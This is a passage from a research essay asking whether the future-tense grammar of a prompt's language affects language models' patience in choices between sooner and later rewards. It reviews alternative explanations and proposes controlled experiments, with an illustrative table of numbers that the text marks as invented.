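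Although the model represented time clearly, it often chose an investment that would pay out years after the deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe this as a rich internal representation with weak influence on behaviour. A German prompt could therefore lead such a model to represent a reward as closer without changing its answer. This objection is weaker for the strongest models, which nearly always kept to the deadline.

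The exact dates in the offers are a further difficulty. When Banerjee and Urminsky gave people offers with dates, tense no longer made a difference. A model's prompt also contains exact dates, so tense adds little information.

### Five other ways for language to change an answer

Prompt language could still affect patience if the savings hypothesis is false. The table lists five possible routes.

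| Route | How it would change the answer | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Tense in the prompt | A future marker carries associations with the future | Changing only the tense, within one language, changes the answer |
| Certainty words | Words like "may", in the prompt or the model's reasoning, make payment seem doubtful | The gap follows how often these words appear and shrinks when payment is guaranteed |
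| Imitation | The model reproduces what writers in that language say about money and waiting | Languages with the same future marking but different attitudes to saving get different answers |
| Country cue | The language suggests where the user lives, and so which prices and interest rates apply | Stating the same country in every prompt removes most of the gap |
| Competence or translation | The model misreads the offer, or the translation changes it | The gap comes with more errors on easy questions and shrinks with better models or translations |

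Unlike all of these, a stored habit of the kind Chen describes should make the gap follow the weak-FTR and strong-FTR labels even when the prompts contain no tense and are alike in every other respect listed here.

The preprint *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* suggests how a few words could affect a model's patience. Like people, models were more patient when the amounts of money were larger. The preprint also examined embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with related meanings near each other. Large amounts were closer to words about delay and the future, and the preprint proposes that this closeness biases the model's choice.

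If that is right, a future marker might make a model more patient, because "will" presumably also lies close to words about the future. This is the opposite of Chen's prediction. If both options carry the marker, the associations may cancel out. The proposal rests on a correlation, so it needs a test that varies tense directly. Robertson and colleagues count at least eight experiments with people in which the tense of the offers made no significant difference.

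Models express different amounts of confidence in different languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) sorted the expressions of confidence in GPT-4o's answers by strength. Strong expressions made up 42% of the total in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. In Japanese, 59% were weak.

Given these figures, the modal account and the savings hypothesis make different predictions for Japanese. If confident language makes a model patient, it should be more patient in German and Mandarin than in English, as the savings hypothesis also predicts. But it should be less patient in Japanese, where the savings hypothesis predicts more patience because Japanese is a weak-FTR language. The expressions described the model's confidence in its own answers, so they are only a rough guide to how it would describe a future payment.

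A model's handling of risk also seems to affect its patience. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen (2025) used prompts that produced cautious and risk-seeking answers to find a single direction in the activations that ordered models' choices between lotteries. Steering a model along this direction towards risk seeking lowered its discount rate, and steering it towards risk aversion raised the rate. The same steering had only a weak effect on how selfishly the models divided money, and this effect varied between models.

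A prompt language that makes a model more cautious could therefore make it less patient without changing how far away the reward seems. Song and colleagues, for example, found GPT-4o more risk-averse in Chinese than in English. But Leng and Nguyen steered the models directly, so their result doesn't show that changing the language has the same effect. They also note that the link is reversed in people, who tend to be more patient when they are more risk-averse.

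Goli and Singh found a related pattern in GPT-4's explanations, which discussed risk more as the gap between the two payments grew, regardless of the interest rate. This fits the modal account. However, the explanations discussed risk less in strong-FTR languages, which is inconsistent with that account.

A model prompted in German may imitate the answers of German writers. Models also adopt preferences very readily. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and a Qwen model that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, two invented currencies of equal value. Anyone would take the larger sum, so this choice is no evidence that people like Tenits more. The models still favoured Tenits in their own choices, about as strongly as when they were told that people had chosen fewer Tenits over more Tanas.

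Another of their experiments used real research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. GPT-4o's choices implied a weight of 1.79 when it based its answers on an abstract reporting that people weight losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, and 1.04 when the abstract reported 1.07. GPT-4o adopted loss aversion even though the papers described it as a bias. The effect was much smaller in Qwen, whose choices implied weights of 1.17 and 1.05.

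The prompts in the loss-aversion experiment included an instruction to use only the information provided, which is close to asking for imitation. The currency experiment had no such instruction, so it is better evidence that models adopt preferences without being asked to. In both experiments, though, the information was in the prompt, and a remark about thrift somewhere in the training text is likely to have a weaker effect.

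It is also unclear how well a prompt's language alone leads a model to imitate that language's speakers. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) compared Chinese and English prompts and found that they didn't consistently produce the style of thinking that psychologists associate with each culture. Chinese prompts also made Song and colleagues' simulated respondents less realistic.

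*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) varied the prompt language and the user's stated country separately. Naming a country in an English prompt moved three models' answers towards collectivist values by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations. When the country was already stated, switching to the local language had a smaller effect, making Claude's answers even more collectivist but moving Gemini's back towards individualism. A fixed property of a language, such as its future marking, can't easily explain effects in opposite directions.

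However, models don't always infer the country from the language. *CULEMO* (2025), a test of how well models predict emotional reactions in different cultures, compared prompts in the local language with and without the country's name. Naming the country improved GPT-4's accuracy by 21% in Hindi but only 1% in Spanish. Hindi alone therefore gave GPT-4 much less information about the user than the country's name did.

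Asking a model a question in another language can also produce different answers from asking it in English to answer as a native speaker of that language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, gave eight models 600 questions about problems with friends, family, partners and colleagues. The models answered either in one of twelve languages other than English or in English as a native speaker of that language. When they had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing and finding a less direct approach, the English-speaking personas chose confrontation more often. Some of the difference may come from translation, because the researchers used a model to translate the questions.

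**Competence and translation.** In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave four models 500 mathematics problems in several languages and controlled which language the models reasoned in. When all the reasoning was in English, the models solved 88% of the problems posed in Spanish and 57% of those posed in Swahili. The models seem to have lost information while reading the Swahili questions, unless the automatic translation had already lost it.

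Misreading makes choices noisier. The choice rule that Goli and Singh used shows that the effect of noise on apparent patience depends on how patient the model is. In the table, waiting a year earns 50%, and the noise parameter μ is either 0.2 or 0.6.

| Yearly discount rate | P(later) if μ = 0.2 | P(later) if μ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 200% (impatient) | 3% | 24% |
| 10% (patient) | 82% | 63% |

More noise makes the impatient model look more patient and the patient model look less so. If poor comprehension caused the language gap, GPT-4 should have chosen the later reward more often in languages it handled badly, and today's more patient models should choose it less often in the languages they handle badly. An effect of grammar has no reason to change direction in this way. (If a model reacts to a confusing question by always taking the sooner reward, the prediction is different, so researchers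 would need to check how it fails.)

### Models often reason in English

If a model always wrote its chain of thought in the language of the question, a French prompt would lead to many French sentences about the future, all with French tenses. Grammar would then have many more chances to affect the choice than it has through the prompt alone.

However, models often reason in a different language from the question. Tam and colleagues found that two of the larger models they tested, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, consistently reasoned in English, whatever the input language. In over 90% of cases, the reasoning and the final answer were in different languages. Some models reasoned about Japanese and Korean questions in the original language or in Chinese. When a French or German user asks a model that reasons in English, it works out the answer in English and then writes it in the user's language.

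Explanations that rely on the grammar of the reasoning are weaker when the model does not reason in the language of the prompt. If it reasons in English about both a German and a French question, it uses English future grammar for both. Korean is a strong-FTR language, but a model may reason about a Korean question in Chinese, which is a weak-FTR language. If grammar in the reasoning matters, answers should follow the reasoning language rather than the prompt language.

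Models' tendency to reason in English isn't fixed. Tam and colleagues changed the reasoning language by starting the model's reasoning with a typical opening word, such as "Primero" for Spanish. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) also found that reasoning converged towards English, and that opening words kept it in the user's language in ten languages, with Swahili the exception. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes models trained to reason in Japanese, Portuguese, German and other languages.

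It also does not explain away the 2023 results. GPT-4 either answered directly, with no written reasoning, or wrote out its reasoning in the prompt language first. The second case is informative because GPT-4 wrote whole paragraphs in German, French or Hindi. If the grammar of the reasoning drove the gap between weak-FTR and strong-FTR languages, these paragraphs should have widened it. The estimates give no sign that the gap grew, though they are too imprecise to establish that it shrank.

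When a model answers directly, it leaves no written reasoning to inspect. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that models make key decisions in an internal space closest to English even when the input and output are in another language. If that applies to choices about money, the model may represent a German question and a French one similarly by the time it picks an option.

### The best arguments on each side

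The case for a grammar effect is stronger than the missing tense may suggest. Grammar appears in nearly every sentence of the training text, while remarks about saving are rare, so a model trains on far more examples of future marking than of German attitudes to thrift. Models can acquire habits specific to one language, as Wang and colleagues found with causal order. The language of reasoning may even affect how they approach a problem. Tam and colleagues report that reasoning in Chinese correlates with dividing a problem into smaller goals (0.51), and reasoning in English with working backwards from the goal (0.30). Researchers can steer models' internal representations of both tense and time preference. If these representations overlap, even a small effect of grammar could change a choice that was close to 50–50.

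That overlap is the weak point of the case. The evidence comes from different models doing different tasks, and none of it connects future marking to patience. The argument also doesn't explain why the push should favour the sooner reward, when the preprint on framing suggests that associations with the future favour the later one.

The case against applying the hypothesis to a machine starts with the offer, which states the date and, in English, has no tense. Only a stored habit could therefore produce the effect. That habit would have to be specific to the prompt language, even though the model shares much of its processing across languages. It would also have to appear in different models, but the order of the 22 languages changed between models. Imitation, country cues and misreading can all produce gaps between languages without such a habit, and there is some direct evidence for each.

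The case against applying the hypothesis to a machine is stronger than the case for it. Grammar could affect a model's answers, but the existing results can be explained without such an effect, and the habit behind it would probably be weak compared with the other influences on those answers.

### What a match with people would show

If researchers confirmed that models give more patient answers in German than in French, and that the difference was about as large as among the students in Murten, the result might seem to be new support for Chen, because a model has no Swiss upbringing, family or bank account that could explain the difference.

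A language model learns from text that people wrote. If German speakers are more patient, their writing probably reflects it, whether the cause is their grammar, their religion or a tradition of thrift. If grammar and culture are equally likely explanations of the human gap in patience, and an imitating model would reproduce that gap 80% of the time under either explanation, then seeing the model reproduce it leaves the two equally likely. The match would be evidence that the model imitates well, but it wouldn't independently confirm the hypothesis about humans, because the model's answers derive from the same people's writing.

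A model's answers could also match the hypothesis because the model was trained on the research literature. Chen's 2013 article had more than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar by November 2024, so a recent model's training text almost certainly includes the claim that German speakers are patient. Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that published findings about human biases can become self-fulfilling when models adopt them. So a model could repeat Chen's conclusion in its choices even if the conclusion were false. It is somewhat reassuring that the models in the preprint on framing did not reproduce every published human pattern. For example, they discounted exponentially, whereas people discount hyperbolically.

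If the model's answers did not match, we would learn just as little about people, because bilinguals and multilingual models acquire their languages in very different ways. A habit that takes a lifetime of speaking to form may never form in a model.

A model could provide independent evidence only if researchers controlled what it learned, for instance by training two models on the same text with the future marking altered for one. If the two then differed in patience, that would show that marking alone can change choices in a system that learns from text. Researchers would still need experiments on people to find out whether it changes human choices.

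## Separating language from topic, framing and culture

Training two models on text with different grammar would be expensive. It is cheaper to change an existing model's prompt one element at a time, but translating a prompt changes several elements at once. The German version of a question may offer a slightly different reward, describe it differently and suggest that the user is in a different country. If the model's answer changes, any of these differences could be the cause.

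| What may have changed | Example | Hold fixed | Vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English or German | Reward, dates, framing, stated country | The language of the prompt |
| Topic (what is being traded) | Money, days of good health, tonnes of carbon dioxide | Language, delays, framing, stated country | The thing traded |
| Framing | "€100 today" or "€100 today and €0 in a year" | Language, amounts, dates, stated country | The description of the options |
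| Culture or country | A user in Germany or in Ireland | Language, reward, dates, framing | The stated country |

To isolate a grammar effect, researchers also have to change the tense while the language stays the same.

A result about one topic may not hold for another. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* compared three models' advice with surveys of people's values in ten countries. On a five-point scale, advice about women's careers after marriage was 1.85 points more individualist than the surveys, while advice about challenging a manager was 0.26 points less individualist. Chen's hypothesis covers saving, smoking and exercise, so a language effect that appears only in answers about money would be weak support for it.

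### Translating the question

Goli and Singh relied on GPT's translations, so an odd phrase in the German prompt could have influenced every German answer. A safer procedure has at least two translators per language work independently. Someone who hasn't seen the original then translates each version back, and the researchers look for changes in meaning.

Back-translation is a poor check on tense, though. A good translator would turn *Du bekommst in einem Monat 1.000 Euro* ("you get in one month 1,000 euros") into "You will get €1,000 in a month", because that is natural English. If the English original said "will", the back-translation would match it even though the German has no future marker. Native speakers therefore need to check the verb forms directly and judge whether the options sound equally certain in each language.

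Some recent studies of other subjects used parts of this procedure. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, reused the translations from a survey of people, so for part of their test the models read the questions in the same languages as the participants. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, had a native Norwegian speaker translate their questions and spot-checked the meaning. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) put the whole prompt, including the instructions, into Chinese, which avoids mixing languages.

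Prompts shouldn't always be written in English first, because English would then be the only language whose prompts were never translated. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) started from dilemmas written in Chinese and used prompts in six languages with the same task and scoring rules. Researchers comparing German and English could write half the questions in German first.

### Rewards and framing

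The reward has to mean the same thing in each language. Goli and Singh's "tokens" may have become casino chips in some translations, which would have changed the topic as well as the language. Money is clearer, but converting an amount into another currency changes the number in the prompt, and *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* found that models are more patient when amounts are larger. A comparison of German and English can avoid this problem by using euros in both languages, since people in Ireland speak English and use euros.

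The same preprint found that models respond to other changes in framing that affect people. One is the hidden-zero effect, which *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) illustrates with someone who is indifferent between £100 today and £120 in 25 weeks. If the first option becomes "£100 today and £0 in 25 weeks", the person prefers to wait. Adding "£0 today" to the later option makes no difference. A translator who added "and nothing later" for clarity could make a model look more patient in that language. Models also showed a sign effect, which in people means discounting gains more steeply than losses. So every version should state the same amounts and dates, and describe every amount as a gain.

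Some models are much less sensitive to framing than others. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between risky payoffs. Conversational models often changed their choices when the researchers reordered the options, turned gains into losses or asked for an explanation. Models trained for mathematical reasoning were far more consistent. If this also holds for choices over time, such models would be good subjects for a language experiment, because accidental differences in framing would affect them less.

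### Both orders of the options

Position bias is strongest when the options are equally attractive, which is also when a language effect would be easiest to see. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between two investments, varying their expected return and risk. When the investments were identical, an unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%, but nine of the 12 models gave one label more than 95% on average.

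In seven of the models, Buchanan and Foster also counted how often the choice stayed in the same position when they swapped the options. This never happened when one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of pairs that involved a real trade-off and 42% of pairs that were about equally attractive.

Showing each order equally often, as Goli and Singh did, doesn't fully remove the effect of position bias. Suppose a model prefers the later reward by 1 unit of log-odds in both German and English. In German it has no position bias, so it chooses the later reward 73% of the time. In English, listing an option first adds 3 units in its favour, so the model chooses the later reward 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second, for an average of 55%. The languages differ by 18 percentage points although the preference is the same.

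Buchanan and Foster avoid this by averaging the log-odds instead of the shares. In the English example, the log-odds of the later reward are 1 + 3 = 4 in one order and 1 − 3 = −2 in the other. Their average is 1, the same as in German. The correction is exact only if position shifts the log-odds by the same amount in opposite directions in the two orders.

Written reasoning does not replace this correction. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to reason before choosing, the position bias grew in all of them, rising from 0.17 to 2.63 units in Llama 3.1 8B. The number of options also has to stay the same across languages, because adding a third investment that was worse than both others changed the odds between the original two, though it should have had no effect.

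### Rewording as a baseline

A difference between a model's German and English answers means little if its answers to two English versions of the question differ just as much. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, studied the same problem with medical questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they changed the patient's gender and 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence, so the first figure alone is not enough to show gender bias. They also repeated an earlier analysis of how patients' gender and writing style affect models' advice, and only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect beyond that of paraphrasing.

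Rewording can change an estimated preference too. Buchanan and Foster presented the same investments in three ways. One estimate for Llama 3.1 8B implies that it would switch from an investment with a 5% expected return and a 10% standard deviation to one with a 20% standard deviation only if the expected return rose to about 8.1%. When the options were in a compact list, the required return was only about 5.05%. So the model looked clearly risk-averse or almost indifferent to risk, depending on the layout. Gemma 4's estimates barely changed, so researchers have to measure this sensitivity for each model.

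Comparing languages requires several independent wordings in each language. Suppose the share of later choices has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across wordings in the same language. With one wording per language, the standard error of the German–English gap is 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points, so a 7-point gap would be only 1.2 standard errors. With ten wordings per language, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points, and the same gap is 3.9 standard errors. Repeating the same wording thousands of times doesn't reduce this error, because the variation comes from differences between wordings.

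*Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that models' answers about cultural values were fairly consistent within a language and differed more between languages. This suggests that some language effects are larger than the effect of rewording, but it doesn't establish that the effect on patience is one of them.

Heavier paraphrasing can also change more answers. In one test by Yang and colleagues, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text altered rose from 5% to 60%. Translation replaces almost every word, so a light paraphrase is too easy a baseline to exceed, and the independent wordings should differ as much as possible. A fair baseline for tense is easier to find. Changing *bekommst* to *erhältst* replaces a present-tense verb with a near-synonym in the same tense.

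### Amounts and answer probabilities

The offers should be close to the model's point of indifference, where it is equally likely to choose either reward. An answer to such an offer provides about five times as much information about the log-odds as an answer to an offer the model accepts 95% of the time. Researchers can find the right range with a small pilot. *EconEvals* (2025) similarly offers a choice between $100 now and various larger sums at several later dates. The final offers should be the same in every language and cover the point of indifference in each. Some models may have no such point, since Tak and colleagues found that most of the models they tested don't trade money against delay in a regular way.

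*EconEvals* also includes a competence test, in which the prompt states an interest rate and the model has to choose accordingly. Running this test in each language would show whether the model can do the calculation equally well in all of them. If it fails more often in German, a gap between languages on the ordinary questions may reflect poor comprehension.

A model's answer probabilities can shift even when its answers stay the same. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, but changing the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. An effect of language on patience could be just as hard to see in a model's choices.

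Reading the probabilities directly also avoids the need for a large sample of answers. With a single wording, detecting a 7-point gap near indifference would take about 800 sampled answers per language. Rios-Sialer and colleagues restrict each choice to a single answer token, which makes its probability easy to compare across prompts.

Researchers still need to sample answers, because some companies don't reveal the probabilities and a model may answer with something other than a label. In Buchanan and Foster's test, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the labels. If this happens more often in one language, comparing only the probabilities of "1" and "2" would hide that difference. When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer depends on the reasoning it wrote, so researchers have to sample many chains of thought.

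### Prompt, reasoning and reply

The languages of the prompt, the reasoning and the reply can each affect an answer, so researchers should control them separately. Nguyen and colleagues varied the prompt and reply languages in five models, using questions about ethics, culture, health and society. The table shows the average reply length in words.

| | English reply | Norwegian reply |
|---|---|---|
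| English prompt | 428 | 204 |
| Norwegian prompt | 268 | 345 |

English replies were 37% shorter when the prompt was in Norwegian, and Norwegian replies were 41% shorter when the prompt was in English, so the models evidently wrote less when the prompt and reply languages differed. Comparing English and Norwegian prompts while requiring English replies to both would therefore mix the effect of the prompt language with the effect of switching languages. Separating the two effects requires testing all four combinations of prompt and reply language.

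This could matter for patience if a model that writes less reasoning considers fewer arguments for waiting. A length limit that is long enough for English can also cut off the reasoning in another language. When prompt and reply were both in Norwegian, the replies used about 31% more text tokens than the all-English ones despite having fewer words, and the replies that broke off mid-sentence were mostly Norwegian.

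When a model chooses between two rewards, it can reply with just "1" or "2", which removes the reply language from the experiment. Language can then vary only in the prompt and the reasoning. Tam and colleagues started the reasoning with a typical word of the desired language. This method allows a model to reason in German about an English question, or in English about a German one.

### A control for the instruction itself

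Suppose researchers tell a model to reason without the future tense, and it becomes more patient. The change could be due to tense, but it could also be due to the model having to monitor its wording. An active control tests the second explanation by using a similarly demanding instruction that doesn't restrict the future tense.

In an earlier experiment, Jehu-Appiah forbade models to use the verb "to be" and concluded that removing particular words restructured their reasoning. *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints* (Jehu-Appiah, 2026) reports a new experiment on six models and seven kinds of reasoning task. It added a control, a ban on filler words such as "very" and "just", which should have had no effect.

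| Instruction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 83.0% |
| No forms of "to be" | 86.7% |
| Advice on how to reason | 87.2% |
| No forms of "to have" | 88.4% |
| No filler words | 89.7% |

The supposedly irrelevant ban on filler words helped most. Without that condition, the 3.7-point improvement from banning "to be" would have looked like support for the original theory. The earlier finding that the effects of banning "to be" were correlated across models also failed to replicate, with an average correlation of 0.005. Jehu-Appiah now suggests that any restriction helps by disrupting a model's fluent but shallow habits. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, and in Claude Sonnet 4 the ban on "to be" helped slightly more than the ban on filler words.

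An experiment on patience should therefore compare a ban on the future tense with a ban on filler words. The result supports the savings hypothesis only if the ban on the future tense has the larger effect.

### What the model assumes about the user

Random assignment protects against confounding less well in experiments on models than in experiments on people. If a researcher gives a randomly chosen shopper a higher price, the shopper's income and past purchases stay the same. When a model simulates the shopper, those details can change with the price.

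Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed this with 40 grocery products. When they raised a product's price, GPT-4o mini's estimates of what the customer had last paid for it and of what competing products cost also rose. The simulated customers were most likely to buy at intermediate prices, whereas real participants bought less as the price rose. Prompt language could have a similar effect if the model infers the user's country from it.

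Researchers can address this by stating such details in the prompt, but the model may then give one detail too much weight. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing product, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and refused it otherwise, a stricter rule than real shoppers follow. Similarly, stating the user's country could close a language gap by making the model rely mainly on national stereotypes.

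Gui and Toubia had more success when they told the model about the experiment. Telling GPT-4o mini that the price had been drawn at random reduced its average error in predicting purchase probabilities from 0.53 to 0.40. In a patience experiment, researchers could tell the model that the language of the question was chosen at random and doesn't indicate where the user lives. But the prompt shouldn't mention tense, because Chen's hypothesis may be in the model's training data and influence its answers. This version also has the model make a prediction about people, so researchers should use it alongside the ordinary question.

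Leaving the country out of a prompt doesn't make it neutral. Eriksson and colleagues asked four models how acceptable everyday behaviours are. When the English prompt named no society, three models' ratings were closest to those for the United States, and the fourth's were second closest.

Language is also not a reliable substitute for country. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) assumes that a prompt in Danish comes from a Dane, which is plausible, but Arabic and Spanish are each spoken in many countries. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) varies the country within a language, for example by naming Argentina, Colombia or Mexico in Spanish prompts. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) tests every country in all of the study's 20 languages.

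Naming a country in the prompt may affect answers differently in each language. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave six models a survey of cultural values. An instruction to answer as someone from China moved the models' scores about 30% closer to China's when the prompt was in English, but only 7.5% closer when it was in Chinese. This may be partly because the Chinese prompt already suggested China. But naming the United States in Chinese also had almost no effect, so the instruction may have less effect in Chinese whichever country it names. Researchers should therefore check that naming the country changes the answers in each language before they use it as a control.

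### Crossing tense, certainty and country

Both German and English allow the present or future tense for a promised payment, as in *du bekommst* ("you get") and *du wirst bekommen* ("you will get"), so prompts can vary tense and language independently. The future tense also moves the main German verb to the end of the sentence. To keep the word order similar, a prompt can use a subordinate clause, such as *Option 1 bedeutet, dass du in einem Monat 1.000 Euro bekommst* ("option 1 means that you get €1,000 in one month"), where *bekommst* becomes *bekommen wirst* in the future tense.

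Another version adds doubt to both options, with "may" in English and *vielleicht* ("perhaps") in German. Each version appears with no country mentioned, with a user in Germany and with a user in Ireland. Two languages, three wordings and three country conditions make 18 combinations. The invented numbers below show how often a model might choose the later reward.

| Stated country | Wording | German | English | Gap |
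|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Present | 58% | 51% | 7 points |
| None | Future | 57% | 50% | 7 points |
| None | "May" | 49% | 42% | 7 points |
| Germany | Present | 58% | 57% | 1 point |
| Germany | Future | 57% | 56% | 1 point |
| Germany | "May" | 49% | 48% | 1 point |
| Ireland | Present | 52% | 51% | 1 point |
| Ireland | Future | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| Ireland | "May" | 43% | 42% | 1 point |

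Within each language, the present and future wordings differ by 1 point. The 7-point gap between languages remains whether both use the present or the future wording, so tense in the prompt can't explain it.

Replacing the present-tense wording with "may" lowers patience by 9 points in both languages. This confirms that wording can change the model's answers, so the small effect of tense isn't due to a general insensitivity to wording. Since "may" applies equally to both rewards, the drop also suggests that the model treats the later reward as less certain.

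Answers for a user in Germany differ from those for a user in Ireland by 6 points in either language, while switching languages with the country held fixed changes the answers by 1 point. When the prompt names no country, the German answers match those for Germany and the English answers match those for Ireland. The 7-point gap between the languages therefore consists of 6 points from the country that the model infers and 1 point from everything else about the language.

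Testing only a German prompt in the present tense and an English prompt in the future tense would give 58% and 50%. That 8-point difference is consistent with the savings hypothesis, but tense accounts for only 1 point of it.

If each combination has ten independent wordings whose results have a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of each gap is about 1.8 points. The remaining 1-point gap could then easily come from wording alone. The 6-point reduction is probably real, since it is 2.4 times its standard error of about 2.5 points. Using the same ten sentences with each tense and country would make these comparisons more precise.

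Adding any sentence to a prompt can change the answer, so one more control is necessary. Yang and colleagues measured this effect by putting an irrelevant sentence before their medical questions. Here, the prompt could mention that the user has a brother. If that closed the gap as much as naming a country did, the inferred country would not be the explanation.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* crossed language with country but didn't vary tense. Its language effects were also small once the country was stated. They were 0.14 points on the five-point scale for Claude and Gemini, in opposite directions, and a non-significant 0.09 points for GPT-5.4. But these effects concern advice about family and work, not patience.

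### Which result would support which explanation

Other results would point to other explanations. The table assumes that researchers start with a gap of about 7 points between German and English.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Tense in the prompt | The future wording lowers patience by more than a change of synonym does, and the gap closes when both languages use the same tense |
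| A stored habit of future marking | The gap stays near 7 points with the same tense and country, and similar gaps separate many other weak-FTR and strong-FTR languages |
| Certainty | The gap closes when both prompts guarantee payment |
| Country cue | Naming the same country closes the gap, and naming different countries recreates it within one language |
| Imitation of a language's writers | A gap remains when the country is the same, but languages with the same future marking also differ from one another |
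| Translation or framing | The gap changes greatly between independent translations |
| Topic | The gap appears for one kind of reward but not for others |
| Comprehension | The model makes more errors in one language when the prompt states an interest rate, and the gap closes in models that make few errors in either |
| Position bias | The gap closes after researchers average the log-odds over both orders |

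Several explanations can be partly right, so the size of each change matters more than whether it is statistically significant. For instance, if naming the country reduced the gap from 7 points to 4, the country cue would explain less than half of the gap.

A stored habit is the hardest explanation to establish. Even if a gap between German and English remained after every other control, the experiment would need many more pairs of languages, for the same statistical reasons that limit the 22-language comparison.

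Researchers could test this more directly by keeping the prompt in German, naming the same country, and having the model reason in either German or English. If future marking in the reasoning reduces patience, the model should choose the later reward less often after reasoning in English. Telling it to avoid the future tense in its English reasoning should then partly reverse this drop, but telling it to avoid filler words should not.
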